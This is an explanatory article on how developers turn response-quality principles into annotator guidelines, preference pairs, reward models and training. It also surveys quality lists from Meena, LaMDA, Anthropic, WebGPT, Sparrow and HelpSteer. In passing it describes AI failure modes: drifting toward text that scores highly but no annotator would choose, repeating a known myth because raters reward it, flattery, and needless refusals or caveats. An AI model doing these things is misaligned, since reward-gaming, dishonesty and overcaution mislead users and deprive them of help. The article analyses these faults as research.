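# Principles of response quality for training dialogue and long-form answer models

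## What is a response-quality principle, and where does it enter training?

A response-quality principle is a general quality that developers want a language model's responses to have, such as usefulness, safety or support in an identifiable source. Developers need such principles when they train a model to hold a conversation or to write long-form answers, which are answers of a paragraph or more to questions with no single correct wording. A principle is too general to train a model by itself, so someone has to turn it into rules, which are specific instructions that a response either follows or breaks, and then into data a model can learn from. People paid to write, rate or compare responses are called annotators, though papers also call them labelers, raters or crowdworkers.

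### Why predicting text is not enough

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given "Why is the sky blue?", it may produce an explanation or a list of more questions, such as "Why is grass green?" The list is also a valid prediction, because the question appears in lists on many web pages.

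Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. At OpenAI, they turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In their tests, size alone did not fix this mismatch. Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

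Further training needs a target, and for some requests a short program can supply one by comparing a sum with the known answer, or by checking that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Open questions are harder to score, and researchers long settled for counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that ROUGE-L did not distinguish valid long answers from invalid ones, and pointed to questions such as "What causes traffic?", which have many plausible answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) tested a wider set of automatic measures against human judgements and found none that was reliable across different kinds of answer pairs. Always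 picking the longer answer did well enough to show how brittle the measures were.

Word-matching scores follow human ratings poorly on open questions. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from seven language models, then measured how closely automatic scores matched the order of those ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On factual questions with closed answers, ROUGE-L reached between 0.44 and 0.75, depending on which model had written the answers. On open questions from the site Yahoo! Answers, it fell to between −0.14 and 0.29. GPT-4, prompted to judge the same open answers in a fine-grained way, reached between 0.55 and 0.84. A language model can therefore score open answers tolerably well, but somebody still has to decide what it should look for.

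### From a principle to a preference pair

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic form of this further training into three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples to imitate. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token prediction as before, except that usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Datasets have since grown to around a million prompts, and strong models now write most of the example answers, according to Lambert in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book. People still write them for unfamiliar or specialised tasks, such as those in healthcare and law.

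After this step the model answers questions, some of them badly. The same lecture illustrates the next step with two candidate responses to a user who asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it is "basically just physics".

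Suppose the developer's principle is usefulness, meaning that a response should meet the need behind the request. The written instruction to annotators might then be to prefer the response that gives the reader an actual explanation. An annotator reads the instruction, the question, and responses A and B, and picks A. This adds one preference pair to the dataset, made up of the prompt, response A marked "chosen", and response B marked "rejected".

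That record contains neither the principle nor the annotator's reason. Response A is also slightly longer and more formal than B, and it contains a technical term. The pair does not show which of these differences mattered, so a model can learn the intended quality only if other pairs in the dataset vary them separately.

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. Suppose response B had competed with the claim that the sky reflects the blue of the sea. The claim is false, but it is clear and sounds like an explanation, so an annotator who knows no physics might well choose it. Even an annotator who knows better has to choose something when both responses are wrong. In either case, nothing in the resulting pair would show that the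 chosen response was wrong.

### From pairs to a score

Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Because annotators don't give scores, developers choose a formula that links scores to choices, then adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices likely.

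The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). As Lambert shows, writing each strength as e to the power of a score r allows the score to be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

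If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

The loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator actually made:

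loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Each pair's influence on the scores is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the wrong outcome. A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by one point has about 2.7 times the influence of a pair that it ranks correctly by one point, and pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

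For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. Their reward models predicted the choices of annotators who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Some developers have also tried to use how strongly annotators preferred a response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the sigmoid, so that the reward model had to separate the scores more when one response was clearly better. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

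The formula is a convenient approximation. It cannot represent circular preferences, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores can satisfy all three preferences. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists this among several ways real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences also shift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one.

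The scale also has no natural zero, and a score of 2 does not mean "good" or "true". The InstructGPT team gave the scores a reference point by shifting them so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero. The score is still a prediction of what annotators would choose, so the answer about the sea would score well if they tended to choose it.

### From a score to a trained model

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the answering model unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If four answers to the sky question score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the answer with 0.7. To avoid generating n responses every time someone asks a question, developers can collect the winners, typically out of 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and fine-tune the model on them. This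 variant is usually called rejection sampling.

Reinforcement learning changes the model more directly. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. No annotator takes part at this stage; the InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Over many rounds, answers like A should become more common and answers like B rarer. (Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

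The danger is that the reward model only stands in for the annotators. With enough training, the model can drift towards odd text that scores highly and that no annotator would have chosen. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which here is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

training reward = r(response) − β × log(P_new(response) / P_start(response))

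P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the response, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. With β at 0.05, a response that is now 100 times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(P_new/P_start) over the current model's responses.

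Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the ideal result of this trade-off, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and their scores are again 2 and 1, the ideal model is 2.7 times as likely to write A as B with β at 1, 7.4 times with β at 0.5, and about 22,000 times with β at 0.1. A weak penalty thus turns a mild preference of the annotators into a near-certainty in the model's behaviour, and it also amplifies any error in the reward model's scores.

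Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models have no such penalty. In developing a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. Much of this newer training takes its reward from programs that verify a result, which are harder for a model to exploit than a learned score. The original reason for the penalty still applies to open answers that a reward model has to score.

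### Four places where a principle can act

Developers can introduce a principle at the start, through the instructions to people who write example answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their annotators to infer what the user wanted and to consider whether a response was truthful and whether it might do harm. For the sky question, an instruction might ask the writer to name the cause and then explain it in plain words. The model imitates the resulting answers, but the instruction is not in the training data. If a strong model writes the examples, the instruction goes into that model's prompt.

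A principle can also take the form of criteria for people who compare answers. These annotators only need to judge which answer is closer to ideal, without knowing what an ideal answer looks like. The criteria are still long, and Lambert describes intricate documents, agreed between the developer and the company that supplies the annotators, that cover corner cases and state which considerations take priority.

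In both routes, a person weighs all the qualities at once. A developer who wants to control the weighing can instead give different qualities separate reward signals and combine them during training. The recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which Lambert covers, combined rewards from automatic checks with rewards from preference models. In the sky example, a program could check the one-sentence limit while a reward model scored the explanation. Both responses meet the limit, so the reward model's score would decide between them. By setting the weights on these rewards, the developer explicitly decides how much each principle matters.

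Finally, a principle can be text that a model reads when it judges responses in place of an annotator, which is called AI feedback. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and includes an instruction to disregard length. Many developers now use such judgements to create preference data. The model reads the principle each time it judges, and a developer can change a criterion and have the same responses judged again without hiring anyone. If the prompt lists accuracy, the judging model has grounds to reject the answer about the sea, provided it gets the optics right.

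## Which qualities do developers ask for in a response?

Developers have written many lists of the qualities a response should have. The lists overlap a good deal. They usually differ because one team had seen, or feared, a particular failure in its own models.

### From making sense to being harmless

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), the team behind Google's chatbot Meena, have one of the shortest lists. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, they asked for two qualities, sensibleness and specificity. A sensible response is completely reasonable in its context, and annotators had to reject anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. The team thus treated factual accuracy as part of sensibleness, not as a separate quality.

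Rating replies only on whether they make sense favours a bot that gives generic answers. The team built a simple program, GenericBot, that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Annotators judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time. The second quality is therefore specificity, which means that a reply fits this conversation and not dozens of others. If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is both. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. People in the same study made sense 97% of the time but were specific much less often, so a quality can be worth asking for even if good conversation does not need it in every reply.

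In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept both qualities for Google's next dialogue model and added a third, interestingness. In their example, a user asks how to throw a ball. Answering that you pick it up and then throw it is sensible and specific, but describing how to swing the arm and when to let go would be more satisfying. The team grouped these three qualities as "quality" and added two more principles, safety and groundedness. Safety meant avoiding risks of harm and unfair bias. Groundedness meant that authoritative external sources could support a response's claims about the world, and the team included it because language models tend to produce plausible statements that contradict such sources. They scored each quality separately from annotators' labels, partly because a low score shows developers what to repair.

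At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a larger question, namely what it would mean for an assistant to be aligned with human values. They answered that it should be helpful, honest and harmless:

- A helpful assistant attempts the task, does so concisely, asks for details that it needs, and suggests a better approach when the request is ill-informed.
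- An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty, and does not misrepresent its own abilities.
- A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, declines to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they are simple and memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from such a system. In an appendix, they acknowledged that the three overlap. If failing to help someone counts as harming them, and being harmed is never in a person's interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same. Honesty follows too, since people value it. They kept helpfulness and harmlessness apart because, in practice, it is easier to tell active harm from a failure to help. They listed honesty separately because it is important and distinct enough to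 deserve attention.

By the same reasoning, they considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction and carries out instructions as the person meant them. They thought it was a good candidate but left it out of the main definition. So there is no deep reason for having exactly three qualities. A list like this directs developers' attention, and a team with other concerns can reasonably write a different one.

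### Lists for long answers

Teams working on long-form answers worried most about claims that a reader cannot easily check. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to search the web, quote passages and write an answer from them. They asked for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Annotators did not have to check whether it was true, because the team thought independent research would be difficult and subjective.

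DeepMind's Sparrow also looked up information. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, adopted Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" but replaced "honest" with "correct". They divided these three goals into short rules, such as one against claiming to have preferences, feelings or opinions. Two years earlier, Meena's developers had wanted a chatbot that resembled a person, and annotators were meant to reward it for replying that it, too, couldn't get enough of Roger Federer. That reply would break the rule against claiming preferences, because Sparrow's developers wanted a source of information that did not pose as a person.

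*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, a 2023 Microsoft paper by Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, has the most detailed definitions among these early lists. The researchers named five principles, which they later turned into training pairs, and gave annotators the definitions word for word.

Developers want a useful answer to go beyond the literal question. Someone who asks how many trees it takes to produce enough oxygen for one person should get the number and the steps of the calculation, including how much oxygen a person needs in a day and how much a tree gives off. A relevant answer stays on topic and is specific, without padding or remarks that would suit any question. A thorough answer covers the full scope of the question, so advice on reducing a carbon footprint should deal with more than transport. A truthful answer avoids false claims and claims that nobody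 could verify, such as that Abraham Lincoln would have loved video games. A grounded answer cites credible sources that support its claims, reasons logically, and explains what is uncertain and why.

Some of these principles conflict. Each extra perspective makes an answer more thorough but also brings it closer to the rambling that the definition of relevance rules out. In a note on clarity, Rosset and colleagues asked for as little superfluous material as possible, but they gave no rule for deciding when another perspective becomes superfluous.

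| Source | Qualities | How truth enters |
|---|---|---|
| Adiwardana and colleagues | Sensibleness, specificity | A factually wrong response is not sensible |
| Askell and colleagues | Helpful, honest, harmless | Honesty includes accuracy and fitting uncertainty |
| Nakano and colleagues | Relevance, coherence, trustworthy support | A reliable reference or common knowledge backs each claim |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | Quality, safety, groundedness | Authoritative sources support claims about the world |
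| Glaese and colleagues | Helpful, correct, harmless | Rules forbid some false statements, and evidence supports factual claims |
| Rosset and colleagues | Usefulness, relevance, groundedness, truthfulness, thoroughness | Truthfulness is a principle, and groundedness presupposes it |

Safety is missing from the criteria for WebGPT's answers and from the five principles of Rosset and colleagues. A model trained on either list alone would have no stated reason to decline a well-sourced, thorough answer to a dangerous question. (WebGPT's annotators could flag questions that should not be answered, which dealt with part of the problem before anyone compared answers.)

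### Honest, truthful, correct and grounded

The right-hand column of the table contains several different ideas that people often conflate in everyday language. Suppose a user asks how taste works, and a model replies that the tip of the tongue detects sweetness and the back detects bitterness. It cites a school biology textbook with a map of the tongue showing exactly those zones, then adds, "I notice it whenever I drink coffee."

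The claim about the tongue is grounded in the sense that an identifiable source supports it, and most annotators would accept a textbook as a source. But the claim is false. Textbooks printed this map for decades, although every region of the tongue that has taste buds can detect all the basic tastes. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that grounding does not guarantee accuracy, but lets a reader judge a claim by the reliability of its source. Rosset and colleagues require a grounded answer to be truthful. The tongue answer would therefore count as grounded under LaMDA's definition but not under Rosset and colleagues' definition, which makes "groundedness" scores from different papers hard to compare.

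Conversely, if the model had explained taste correctly without citing any sources, its answer would have been truthful but not grounded.

For Sparrow, "correct" meant that an answer passed a particular set of checks, not necessarily that it was true. Annotators judged whether a factual answer was plausible and whether the evidence shown beside it supported it. Other rules covered false statements that annotators might otherwise let pass, such as a claim to have a body. An annotator who had learned the tongue map at school would probably accept the first part of the answer and mark only the remark about coffee as a violation.

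Honesty depends on whether a model asserts what it internally represents as true, which the text does not show. If the model represents the tongue map as accurate, its answer is an honest mistake. The same answer is dishonest if the model represents the map as a myth but repeats it because annotators tend to reward what they already believe. A model could also be truthful but dishonest by asserting something true that it represents as false.

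Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem with InstructGPT. To measure honesty, they would have had to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, and they could not infer the beliefs of what they called a big black box. They measured truthfulness instead, in two ways. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and they counted how often it made things up in tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text. In 2022, InstructGPT made things up in such tasks 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This second measure is closer to groundedness, because a summary that copies an error from an article would pass. The team wrote that its measures captured only a small part of truthfulness.

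Glaese and colleagues gave a similar reason for provisionally using "correct": their methods did not address honesty directly. Anthropic kept honesty as a goal, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) leaves it out of the title and acknowledges that the techniques improved honesty but addressed only a small part of the problem.

Calibration is a part of honesty that can be tested from outside the model. Askell and colleagues asked that a model be right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident, which anyone with an answer key can check over many questions. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large dataset of responses judged by GPT-4, lists honesty and truthfulness as separate qualities on this basis. For honesty, it uses questions with reference answers, so that the judge can see whether the uncertainty in a response matches its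 accuracy. The tongue answer would do badly here too, because it is wrong and expresses no doubt.

Calibration is still a substitute for honesty about what the model knows. A model could learn to imitate a careful expert, hedging on difficult subjects and speaking plainly on easy ones, without using any internal representation of its own knowledge. Askell and colleagues warned that imitating a humble and honest expert was not enough.

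### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for now

The lists so far appeared in research papers. Two large developers have since published long documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, and its *Model Release Notes* record four updates between September 2025 and August 18, 2026. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its main author, Amanda Askell, was also the first author of the 2021 paper on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. OpenAI presents the Spec as a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and neither document is evidence of how a model behaves.

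**Accuracy and uncertainty.** Both companies want answers to be accurate and to express appropriate uncertainty. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists expressing uncertainty among its defaults, and the first draft of the spec ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a right answer less desirable, and the InstructGPT paper had already criticized long, hedging answers to simple questions.

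How sure a model should be before it answers without hedging depends on how many points each outcome is worth, not just on how the outcomes are ranked. Suppose a confident correct answer is worth 2 points, a hedged correct answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. If the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer is worth 6p − 4 points on average and a hedged one 2p − 1. The model should therefore answer confidently above 75%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and otherwise give no answer. If a confident wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 4, the ranking is unchanged, but the threshold for confidence rises to about 89%. The higher threshold presumably suits a medical question and the lower one a pub quiz, but someone has to set the threshold for other questions.

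In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set a higher standard of honesty than ordinary manners require. Claude should not tell white lies or use technically true statements to create a false impression. It may choose what to emphasize and deliver bad news kindly. The standard applies only to sincere assertions, so a one-sided essay written at a user's request is not a lie.

OpenAI's August 2026 update clarified what a model should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise. Nakano and colleagues had already found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and Rosset and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The answer "It's not totally clear" makes no false claim about her, but it leaves the user believing that she went to jail. The update also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits,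 which addresses the 2021 demand that a model be honest about what it can do.

None of the early lists names flattery as a fault, although the demand for honesty could be read to cover it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) asks for critical feedback where appropriate, and that version of the Spec tells the model not to be sycophantic, so the facts in an answer should not change with the opinion a user reveals in the question. Askell and Carlsmith also rule out flattery, and they add that Claude should not try to maximize engagement or reliance. The early principle of helpfulness needs correcting here as much as extending, because praise for a weak business plan would count as helpful if helpfulness meant whatever the user likes best. The constitution avoids this by including the user's longer-term interests in helpfulness.

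**Length and tone.** Askell and colleagues wanted help to be as concise and efficient as possible. Since 2024, OpenAI's default has been to be thorough but efficient, which leaves the balance to each case. Tone is just as hard to specify in writing, and OpenAI's release notes show frequent adjustments that a reader of the Spec alone could hardly have predicted. On January 22, 2026, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model's responses more measured. In March it cut back teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in the next model, and in May it reduced overlong and bullet-heavy responses in the one after that.

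**Needless refusal.** The early definitions of harmlessness covered when a model should decline but barely addressed declining too often. Askell and Carlsmith treat excessive caution as a real problem, and their examples include citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and lecturing people who did not ask for it. If Claude declines, it should say so openly and not quietly give a worse answer. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Spec to what it calls safe completion, in which the model helps as far as it safely can instead of either complying fully or refusing outright. OpenAI expected this to make responses near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent.

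### What is new, and what is left to judgement

Much of this was already present in 2021 and 2022. Askell and colleagues had asked for calibration, brevity, candour about abilities and a willingness to redirect a badly framed request. The larger additions concern the relationship between the model and the user. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance that the model should acknowledge the feelings of users who show signs of delusion or mania without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. It also added a section that month discouraging language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance, and in December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. In the earlier lists, the quality of a response depended on the question and perhaps a source, but under the newer guidance it also depends on the user.

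OpenAI also lets users and developers override many of its defaults, such as those on style. A request for a blunt two-line reply can therefore override the default of thoroughness, so an annotator judging that reply needs to know what the user asked for.

Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. Azar describes the 2026 constitution as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on help with bioweapons. Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgement to fixed procedures in most cases because they expect it to work better in situations that nobody anticipated. But this means two careful readers can apply the same passage to the same answer and disagree. For instance, one may see a caveat about drug interactions as calibrated uncertainty, and the other as needless caution.

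Askell and colleagues had already written that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, that all three of their criteria are at least somewhat subjective, and that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how they define the criteria.

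## How is a quality turned into a question an annotator can answer?

After defining a quality, developers need to write a question about it that annotators can answer quickly. They also have to choose the possible answers, tell annotators what to do when in doubt, and decide how to combine several people's answers into one label. Google's team described these choices in detail for LaMDA, so it is a useful example even though newer models have long surpassed it.

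### LaMDA's yes-or-no questions

Thoppilan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with LaMDA on any topic for 14 to 30 turns. Other crowdworkers then read the model's replies in context and judged whether each one was sensible, specific and interesting, answering yes, no or maybe.

Annotators were asked about sensibleness, then specificity, then interestingness, and saw each later question only if they answered yes to the one before it. If an annotator answered no or maybe on sensibleness, the team recorded a no for both specificity and interestingness. Likewise, a reply that an annotator did not find specific could not count as interesting.

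Sensibleness would not be enough by itself, as GenericBot's empty replies had shown. Asking whether a reply is specific rules these out, but a model can pass just by repeating the user's topic. If a user says "I love Eurovision", Thoppilan and colleagues count "Me too" as not specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" as specific. This helps to explain why they wanted a third question. Still, the two older questions were closely related to how human-like chatbots seemed to people. When Adiwardana and colleagues compared several chatbots, sensibleness accounted for 99% of the variation in how human-like they seemed, and specificity for 89%.

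The instructions settled doubtful cases in advance. Annotators who were unsure had to choose the lower rating on all three questions.

Five annotators judged each reply, and it counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said yes. This rule is stricter than it looks, because annotators who find a reply not sensible are not asked whether it is specific and are counted as saying no. If three annotators find a reply sensible and two do not, all three must also find it specific for it to count as specific. If only two of them do, the reply is recorded as not specific, even though most of the annotators who were asked said it was.

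The team collected 6,400 dialogues in this way. The paper's text gives a total of 121,000 turns, but a summary table gives 61,000. Every dialogue had at least 14 turns, so the total must be at least 89,600, and the table's figure cannot include every turn. It is about half the higher figure and may count only the model's turns.

For safety, the team first listed what LaMDA's responses should never do, under harm, unjust impact on people, and misinformation. Crowdworkers held another 8,000 dialogues with the model, totalling 48,000 turns. They chatted naturally in some, raised sensitive topics in others, and tried to provoke a violation in the rest. Before the main labelling began, ten people tested the task on 25 conversations each, and four experts judged 100 conversations to provide reference answers for checking the crowdworkers.

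Three annotators then judged each reply against the objectives. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of them said it did not violate that objective. A reply could therefore count as safe even though all three annotators objected to it. If one saw only harm, another only bias and the third only misinformation, two annotators would still have cleared the reply on each objective.

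About 86% of the labelled replies were safe. Of the roughly 6,500 unsafe replies, annotators marked 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, with some falling under more than one heading. The team merged all the labels into a single safety score. They later called this a key limitation, because a developer who cares more about medical misinformation than about swearing cannot weight the two differently.

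### From labels to a choice of reply

LaMDA learned to predict these annotator labels itself. Each training example consisted of a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality, and a 1 or a 0. The reply "not much" to "What's up?" was labelled 1 for "sensible" in one example and 0 for "interesting" in another. Only the final digit counted towards the loss.

In use, the model writes several candidate replies. For each candidate it takes the name of a quality as further input and calculates the probability that the next token is a 1. This costs little, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply. It discards every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by a formula:

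score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user going to Lisbon in May asks for a tip, and three candidate responses have passed the safety filter. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Candidate reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Have a great trip!" | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.15 |
| "Take tram 28 early in the morning, before the queues." | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.85 |
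| "Don't miss the giant tomato fight, and bring goggles." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.30 |

The user gets the tip about the tram. If all three qualities had the same weight, the reply about the tomato fight would score highest, 2.3 to 2.15, even though the famous tomato fight takes place in Spain in August. The triple weight on sensibleness prevents this without making the safe, empty reply score highest. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the weight because it worked well in practice and gave no deeper reason.

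The third row also shows that the formula does not enforce a rule built into the labels. Under the voting rules, a reply can count as specific only if it also counts as sensible, so a model that had learned the labels perfectly would never put P(specific) above P(sensible). But LaMDA predicts each quality separately, and the formula adds the predictions even when they are inconsistent.

The team used the same predictions to filter training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the model's original training text, kept 800,000 that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the model to write replies like those.

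| Model (2022) | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 2 billion parameters | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% | 84.8% |
| Base model, 137 billion | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% |
| 137 billion, tuned for quality and safety | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% |
| Full LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 93.8% |
| Full LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 95.2% |

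The full versions also learned to look up facts, but most of the gain in quality and safety came before that step. The smallest full LaMDA beat a base model almost 70 times its size on all four measures. On prompts from the adversarial collection, the largest model's share of unsafe replies fell from 12% to about 5%. LaMDA scored higher than crowdworkers on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the crowdworkers were a weak baseline because nobody had trained or paid them to be interesting.

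Annotators answered the same kinds of questions when testing LaMDA as when labeling its training data. The scores therefore show that LaMDA learned to write replies that get a yes, but not how good those replies are, because a barely adequate answer and an excellent one get the same yes-or-no label. Thoppilan and colleagues raised this problem for safety, where some unsafe statements offend far more than others, and suggested that a numerical scale might capture the difference.

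### Rating each quality from 0 to 4

Researchers at Nvidia used such a scale for helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer*, started from the problem that preference pairs don't record why a response won, so a model trained on them may learn to pad its answers. The team therefore asked annotators to rate five attributes separately, each from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is the overall judgement.
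- Correctness means that the response includes all the relevant facts and no errors.
- Coherence means clear and consistent expression.
- Complexity is the depth of expertise that someone would need to write the response.
- Verbosity is the amount of detail.

Complexity and verbosity scores describe a response rather than rate its quality. A verbosity score of 4 may be right for a full report but too high for a quick definition. Scoring length separately makes a reward model less likely to favor responses just because they are long.

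The contractor Scale AI wrote about half of the roughly 10,500 prompts, and the rest came from templates. Many prompts asked for a summary or rewrite of a supplied text. One of Nvidia's models wrote four responses to each prompt, and annotators rated each response independently. Rating responses this way scales better than comparing every pair, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses.

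About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses. They first had to pass an English test, then took a training course that ended with 35 sample responses to rate. The guidelines defined every level of every scale and included worked examples. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and 37,120 rated responses remained after the checks.

The four specific attributes together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness had the strongest correlation with helpfulness, at 0.85, followed by coherence at 0.63. Complexity and verbosity were both near 0.25. The four attributes therefore cover most of what annotators meant by a helpful response, and the remaining 27% is either noise or qualities the team didn't ask about.

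In the first version of HelpSteer, only one person rated each response, so nobody could tell how far a score depended on the annotator. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) used at least three annotators per response and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Its annotators, about 1,000 people, rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, which in effect brought some comparison into the rating task. The team had found that this made the scores better calibrated, because someone who has just seen a much better response will give the other a much lower score.

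The team measured agreement between annotators with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. Agreement was poor at first, at 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence. Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the guidelines, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation, or how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The team filled these gaps, removed unreliable annotators, and kept the three annotations that agreed best. Agreement on helpfulness rose to 0.71 and, after a last round of filtering, to 0.79. By then the team and its contractor had discarded about half of all annotations, so the improvement came partly from clearer questions and partly from leaving out people who disagreed.

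A question can stop being useful when models become good at what it measures. Annotator agreement on coherence reached a kappa of only 0.43, probably because the responses came from stronger models and were almost all coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every response deserves a 4, the few disagreements have a large effect on kappa.

Correctness had the opposite problem. Its correlation with helpfulness rose to 0.94, so one score nearly determined the other, and the five questions did not yield five independent pieces of information. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so the ratings now separated a response's length from its quality.

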